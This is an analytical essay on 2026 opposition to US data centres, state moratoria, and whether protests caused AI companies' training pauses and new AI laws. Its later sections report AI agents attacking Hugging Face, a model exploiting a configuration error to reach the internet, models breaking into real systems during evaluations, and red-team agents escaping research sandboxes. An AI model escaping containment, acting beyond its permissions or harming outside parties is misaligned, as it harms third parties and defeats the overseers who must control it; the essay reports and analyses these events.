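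The two figures of $130 billion match only by coincidence. Heatmap's is more impressive because it counts only cancelled projects, while Data Center Watch's also includes delayed ones. Its public summary doesn't define "delayed", so the word could cover anything from a postponed hearing to years in court. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents would have blocked only about $37 billion of the $130 billion. The Next Web's headline, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026), doesn't mention the delays.

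Heatmap's total for the summer is twice Relae's, and Heatmap considers its own figure an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

This evidence doesn't prove that opposition caused every cancellation. Heatmap counts investments that developers dropped "after sustained local opposition", which shows only that the opposition came first. Relae's breakdown is more informative. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects it lists and zoning bans ended four more, so opposition probably stopped those 11. Developers withdrew the other five, and may also have lacked a customer, a power supply or money.

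### The moratoria of 2026

In July 2026, New York became the first state to halt large data centres. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul's order applies to sites using at least 50 megawatts and lasts for up to a year while officials write environmental standards. The order affects few of the largest projects because the state "has not been a destination" for them, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town struggling after its mill closed.

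Texas matters far more. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until the state had audited them, and he later suspended air permits for them. Critics quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) said his measures had no clear timeline and missed most mid-size projects. In November Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to halt all approvals until the legislature passed new rules. She can probably extend the pause alone after she takes office in January, but Republicans still control the state Senate, so new rules will require a deal with them.

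Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Together, these states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity. Local voters backed new limits in 40 of the 41 ballot measures that National Law Review counted, though many of these only cap a site's size or last for 180 days.

Objectors have less power in Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres. They can oppose a planning application, but they can't force a local vote on it, and only the developer can appeal to ministers against the decision. Even so, Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity better known for defending green belt land, says its supporter list has grown from 400 to 4,000, according to the newspaper report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. The figure is self-reported, and joining a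 list takes little effort, but supporters also study cooling systems and the power grid and file freedom of information requests. The charity's director, Kat Jones, calls the effort "a campaign of nerds" for that reason.

### Whether this slows frontier AI

Published totals of cancelled data centre projects don't show how many reappeared elsewhere. If a company that wants one data centre applies in four towns, and three refuse but the fourth approves, a tracker can record three cancellations even though the company gets its data centre.

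Some data-centre projects probably do move when a state restricts them. The data-centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would push investment out of the state. In *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, Doan, Ford and Eckhouse quote an analyst, Gordon Johnson, who expects Texas projects that have neither power nor permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". Candidates who favoured a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, so developers still have states to choose from. A national moratorium, which some senior House Democrats now want, would keep developers from building in those states but wouldn't stop them from building abroad.

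According to Heatmap, developers cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of 2026. Comparing that sum with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI that year would exaggerate the effect of opposition, because a project's cost is spread over several years.

Electrical capacity is a better measure. Cancellations in 2025 totalled at least 4.7 GW, and Cleanview estimates that November's local votes directly affect 1.6 to 1.9 GW, equivalent to about 3% of the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide. The new pauses mostly do not affect that construction. The state pauses cover far more capacity than the local votes, but developers would never have built all of it. They had asked the Texas grid to connect 474 GW of projects, which Abbott put at about five times the grid's peak demand.

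Delaying a data centre slows an AI company only if the company is short of computing capacity and the site is the bottleneck. This is most likely where grid connections are scarce, because a developer that loses a connected site may have to wait years for another. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the American capacity due to open in 2028, so a delay of a few months there could affect the national total. Johnson thinks Texas projects that have power but lack state environmental permits will be delayed by 12 to 18 months.

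Inside Climate News' *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* describes developers building private gas plants to avoid the queue for the grid, but these plants need an air permit from the state. Cleanview found that 56.1 GW of the planned capacity in the nine states is in projects with gas plants on site. OpenAI is particularly exposed because all its planned sites that aren't yet under construction are in states whose new governors campaigned for a pause, and the gas plants for its half-built New Mexico campus still need an air permit.

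Delaying data centres matters much less if something else, such as chips, is scarcer. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* quotes the energy analyst Brandt Vermillion, who says that if Hinojosa spares projects that already have permits, the supply of chips should worry people more. A company that can't get enough chips loses nothing when the building for them is late. It could also protect its training runs by serving fewer customers, since data centres are used for both.

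Investors seem to have expected the pauses to hurt some companies and spare others. The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* reported that shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell by 9.9% the day after the election, while shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose. Existing data centres become more valuable when new ones are hard to build, so a pause could strengthen Google DeepMind, whose parent company already owns many.

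My guess is that local opposition has hardly slowed frontier training so far, but that long pauses in Texas and a few other states could slow it from about 2028. That could be too late for campaigners who, like Kaufmyn, fear extinction within a few years.

### Allies with different aims

Opposition to data centres has drawn more people than campaigning on AI risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups known to Data Center Watch grew from 396 to 833 in three months. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll before the midterms, 42% of registered voters said limiting data-centre construction was very important or their most important issue, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. This is better evidence that voters care about the issue than any poll provides for AI safety, although Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center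 Election?* (2026) argues that the issue probably changed few votes.

Some AI campaigners want the safety and ethics camps to form an alliance. Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug, told Transformer that the two camps had to come together to make an impact. An alliance also makes sense given the finding that environmental harms mobilise people far more than the risk of extinction does.

The argument against counting opposition to data centres as protest against AI is that most objectors aren't trying to stop AI. Jamil Davis, who canvassed voters in northern Florida, says in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people kept bringing up their utility bills along with data centres. Huffman, who helped win the ban in Upper Sandusky, says she doesn't oppose AI in general.

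Developers can often satisfy people like this, since paying for a substation or a school programme costs far less than losing a site. Governments are already setting up such deals. Hochul's order directs officials to help towns negotiate investment funds that developers would pay for, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). In Ohio, governor-elect Amy Acton wants a moratorium until data centres use union labour, cover their utility costs and supply their own energy. These conditions would not limit which models a company could train.

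Supporters of an alliance can answer that a year's delay is worth having whatever the motive behind it, because governments could use the time to regulate AI. That is true only if the delay affects frontier training and someone uses the time. Safety campaigners also can't easily make their own case at a zoning hearing, where officials are supposed to decide how land is used. A court would probably overturn a refusal based on the risk of extinction.

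Safety campaigners have a better opportunity in the state legislatures that will decide when the pauses end. The conditions proposed in New York, Texas and Ohio cover utility bills, water, jobs and local consent, but not what the computers will be used for. Campaigners could ask legislators to also require operators to report any very large training run to the state. Objectors who want lower bills would have little reason to oppose this, and governments would need the information to enforce a pause in AI development.

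## Whether campaigning caused the pauses and laws of 2026

Upper Sandusky's voters clearly caused its ban on large data centres, but it is much harder to say why OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training in 2026. That year, Illinois and California also passed AI laws, and protests spread to dozens of cities. Campaigners had been asking for pauses and laws since 2023, so they might well conclude that they had finally won some.

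### How to test for a cause

Nobody can rerun 2026 without the protests, and there were too few pauses for statistics. Researchers in this position use process tracing, which means following a decision back through the steps that led to it and asking which explanation fits each step best. If protest caused a company to pause, the evidence should show three things:

- Timing: the protest, or the public anger it stirred up, came before the decision.
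- Contact: the people who made the decision knew about the protest and had some reason to care.
- Stated reasons: someone involved gave it as a reason, if only in private.

A protest must come before a pause or law to have caused it, but when protests are frequent, that order is weak evidence of cause. Hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI halted some of its work later that month. But OpenAI's agents also began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, according to the company's technical report on the incident, and the attack explains the halt much better than the march does.

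A company that credited protesters with a pause would invite more protests, so its silence about them is weak evidence that they had no effect. Checking whether the company's actions match its stated reasons is more useful.

An internal message in which an executive proposed a pause to quieten protesters would nearly prove that campaigning caused the pause. Political scientists call such evidence a "smoking gun", and failing to find it does not settle the question. A Google executive reportedly told staff how much the backlash over Project Maven had hurt the company, which is close to this kind of evidence. No comparable remark has emerged about the pauses of 2026.

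Besides campaigning, possible causes include dangerous incidents, the companies' own safety tests, investors and the government. Earlier in the year, the US government had cited national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Both companies complied until officials reversed the orders. Pressure from staff is only partly a separate cause, because campaigners may have influenced the staff.

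For seven decisions of 2026, the tests give these results:

| Decision | Reason given | Evidence of public or staff pressure | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face attack and a new model's hacking ability | Staff were reportedly worried; none from protest | An incident and test results |
| OpenAI's September training pause | A model had gained internet access | None found | An incident |
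| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training | Better alignment and security | None found | Break-ins by its own models |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | None found | Test results |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not established | Not established | Unknown |
| California's September laws | Not established | Not established; OpenAI had sought stricter rules | Unknown |
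| White House accord | Companies should police themselves | A staff petition and public alarm came first | Unclear, but the terms are not what protesters wanted |

### The training pauses

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its frontier models on research computers in any task where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For the models it meant to release, it later began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August.

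OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily, which suggests that the government did not order it.

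The details fit these reasons well. OpenAI cut risky work off from the internet and reviewed each task separately before letting it resume. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. These measures make more sense as ways to contain a model than as ways to placate protesters. OpenAI also disclosed the two-week pause after the fact, while a company hoping to calm protesters would presumably have announced it in advance. It mentioned neither protesters nor a petition.

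There is some evidence of pressure from employees. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". He doesn't work at OpenAI, so this is second-hand. OpenAI also used the word "pacing" in the title of its statement, three weeks after more than a thousand AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier". But in an interview released on the day of that letter, Altman said that OpenAI had already paused its testing, so the letter can't have caused the first halt. It may have made the later training pause easier to agree on, though a source told Axios that the attack had started the change in thinking at the laboratories.

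Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its new safeguards were part of a wider tightening as models became more capable, not just a reaction to the attack. Other factors may therefore also have influenced the decision. Axios noted that the laboratories were under increased scrutiny, but attributed this to incidents in which models had escaped their safeguards.

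The September pause seems at first to be stronger evidence that campaigning had an effect. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Associated Press, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development*, 2026). Three days later, Amodei and Altman called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models about eight days after that.

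The resignation may well have influenced what the two chief executives said, or at least when they said it. But in June Anthropic had already called for laboratories to consider a coordinated pause, and in July Altman had talked about pacing. The training pause also had a more immediate cause. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

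The best evidence about why OpenAI paused training is how the pause ended. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Public pressure had not eased, and the national walkout was less than three weeks away, which suggests that OpenAI had not paused to relieve that pressure. It reported the restart on 23 October, three days after the walkout. The delay may reflect some concern about publicity, or the report may have taken three weeks to write.

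Anthropic's case is similar, though there is less evidence. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had recently found that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models in its tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff knew about the protesters, since Reichstadter had fasted outside their office the year before, but the partial halt came only after the break-ins.

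Investors are unlikely to have caused Anthropic's pause. Some reportedly wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, so any pressure they applied was probably against pausing.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Holding back a finished product costs money and helps competitors, but the test results were a serious enough reason to do it.

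Campaigners could still have indirectly influenced all four decisions. An AI company that accidentally attacks an outsider will suffer more if the public is already watching, so years of warnings may have made executives more afraid of another attack like the one on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the first attack was frightening enough to have the same effect on its own.

Campaigning may also have had an effect much earlier. Most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, the year of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. If the letter helped persuade companies to write such rules, it contributed to a pause three years later, and tests that look only at the weeks before a decision would miss this. The timing suggests a link, but GPT-4 also made executives and governments take these dangers more seriously in 2023.

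### The laws and the accord

Protest is more likely to influence a law than a training run, because legislators need votes. Evidence of influence would be a sponsor who says that constituents changed her mind, an amendment copied from a campaign's draft, or a legislator who switched sides after meeting protesters. None of this has been established for Illinois's SB 315 or California's September laws. These laws followed years of campaigning, but any AI law passed in 2026 would have, so the timing doesn't show that protest helped. Whether it did is unknown, whereas for the pauses there is good evidence of another cause.

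In California, campaigning has at least one strong rival as an explanation. OpenAI itself asked the state to toughen SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, according to the company's *pacing our model development*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect them better against cyberattacks. OpenAI had begun doing much of this after the Hugging Face attack, and a law would make its competitors bear the same costs. If California adopted such a rule, that would be poor evidence that protesters had brought it about.

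The White House accord followed a longer series of events, but the result was weaker than campaigners wanted. After the Hugging Face attack and the staff letter, Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. This is the clearest sign in 2026 that pressure from AI workers may have influenced the president, although the attack alone could have alarmed him. By the end of September, the controls had shrunk to a voluntary agreement with six technology companies. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

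The companies had been asking for federal and international rules, so Trump gave less than even they wanted. Public alarm could have produced the accord in the limited sense that he may have felt he had to announce something, and a voluntary accord is an easy way to look responsive. But no protest group was asking for companies to police themselves, and Formosa Deportiva calls Trump one of the movement's most important "recruiting sergeants" for proposing that they do.

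### When incidents recruit the protesters

PauseAI's recruitment figures suggest that much of the causation ran the other way, from events to campaigning. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack. They reached 681 in the week Coxon resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", nearly 14 times the implied rate of about 50 a week before the attack. The figures come from PauseAI and were published by the Guardian, according to Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of the resignation, so some of the 681 may have joined because of those.

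Individual recruits describe the same sequence. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who filmed the disruption of the Nvidia dinner, had never taken direct action before. She joined Pull the Plug after growing more alarmed over the summer, citing first the Hugging Face attack and then Coxon's warning.

AI incidents can both bring out protesters and make companies act, so a pause that coincides with a protest may not have been caused by it. Company announcements can also draw people to protest. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown then added to it. Altman and Amodei's statements may have increased PauseAI's recruitment that week more than PauseAI's campaigning contributed to their change of tone.

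Incidents don't explain everything, though. About 300 people had marched in London in February, months before the attack, so alarmed people already had a movement to join. Srednja.hr, a Croatian education site, reported the same news of rogue agents and Coxon's warning, but noted that nobody had yet organised a protest against AI in Croatia. Many Croatians probably found the news as worrying as Emma did. This is weak evidence from one small country, but it fits the idea that alarm leads to protest only where somebody has set up a group.

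### How a movement can use an incident

An incident can show people that something is wrong without making clear what to do about it. In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built stronger barriers around its models, Senator Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Sanders asked for a pause. The political scientist John Kingdon described how advocates keep a proposal ready for years and wait for a problem to attach it to. AI campaigners were in this position in July 2026, after three years of asking for a pause.

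Campaigners also have to persuade people that their proposal fits the problem. An attack on a website gives a company a reason to improve its computer security, which it can do while training larger models. At the London march in November, a protester called Chris told Anadolu that his demand for an "immediate moratorium" on training was separate from concerns about cyber security, according to Yeni Şafak. He feared a superintelligence that might extinguish human life in pursuit of its goals. The attack made his fear easier to believe, but someone could accept every detail of the attack and still think that OpenAI had only needed better security.

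Sanders's call for a pause is the best evidence that campaigners managed to link the two. It meets the tests of timing and contact, because he had visited MIRI five months before the attack, but fails the test of stated reasons, because his newsletter focused on the attack. The clearest sign of campaigners' influence in 2026 is his bill, which has not become law.

Pi and colleagues describe a more successful campaign. In 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey found that someone had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. School officials suggested that the pictures had been deleted and were no longer circulating. Survivors of such abuse and public interest groups kept campaigning until Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish such images. The incident caused public outrage, and the campaigners used that outrage and the victims' cases to get the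 law passed. Their task was easier than that of AI protesters, because the victims could describe what had happened to them and the remedy didn't threaten any large company's main business.

### Which outcomes campaigners have reached

Pi and colleagues sort the results of their 43 disputes over AI into four levels:

- Individual: the people harmed get compensation, or officials reverse a decision about them.
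- System: an institution repairs an AI system or withdraws it.
- Structural: a law, policy or service changes in a way that reaches beyond one system.
- Minimal or unresolved: the response is symbolic, or little changes.

They put the 2023 pause letter on the lowest level because its demand was broad, the harms it warned about were mostly in the future, and it challenged the commercial direction of a whole industry. Publicity and famous supporters could not make up for these disadvantages.

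Several events of 2026 would count as higher outcomes if campaigners had caused them. OpenAI repaired its research systems and shelved a model, both system-level changes. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though a warning does not count as compensation. The laws in Illinois and California are structural changes. But these levels describe what people win by challenging an institution. The repairs had other causes, and nobody has shown that campaigners won the laws. The White House accord is at best a minimal outcome, because nobody can enforce it. The demand for a pause in frontier development remains unresolved. Anthony Aguirre, whose institute published the 2023 letter, told Axios in August that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

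Pi and colleagues' explanation of why the letter failed also suggests that campaigners should now expect more success with rules on testing and monitoring than with a halt. The Hugging Face attack had an identifiable victim and a company that admitted responsibility, which makes a demand for security rules much harder to dismiss than it was in 2023. Extinction is still a prediction, and a pause would cost the companies as much as before. For cases where the worst harm hasn't happened yet, Pi and colleagues advise building up evidence and procedural safeguards first, for example through coordinated freedom of information requests. A campaigner who expects superintelligence within two years may not have time for this.

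Laws, like company promises, can need follow-up pressure. In 2017, Idaho agreed to replace the formula it used to set some people's Medicaid budgets after plaintiffs challenged it, but by 2026 the state had still not fully done so. Campaigners in Illinois and California can still affect whether officials enforce the laws there, whether or not campaigning led to their passage.
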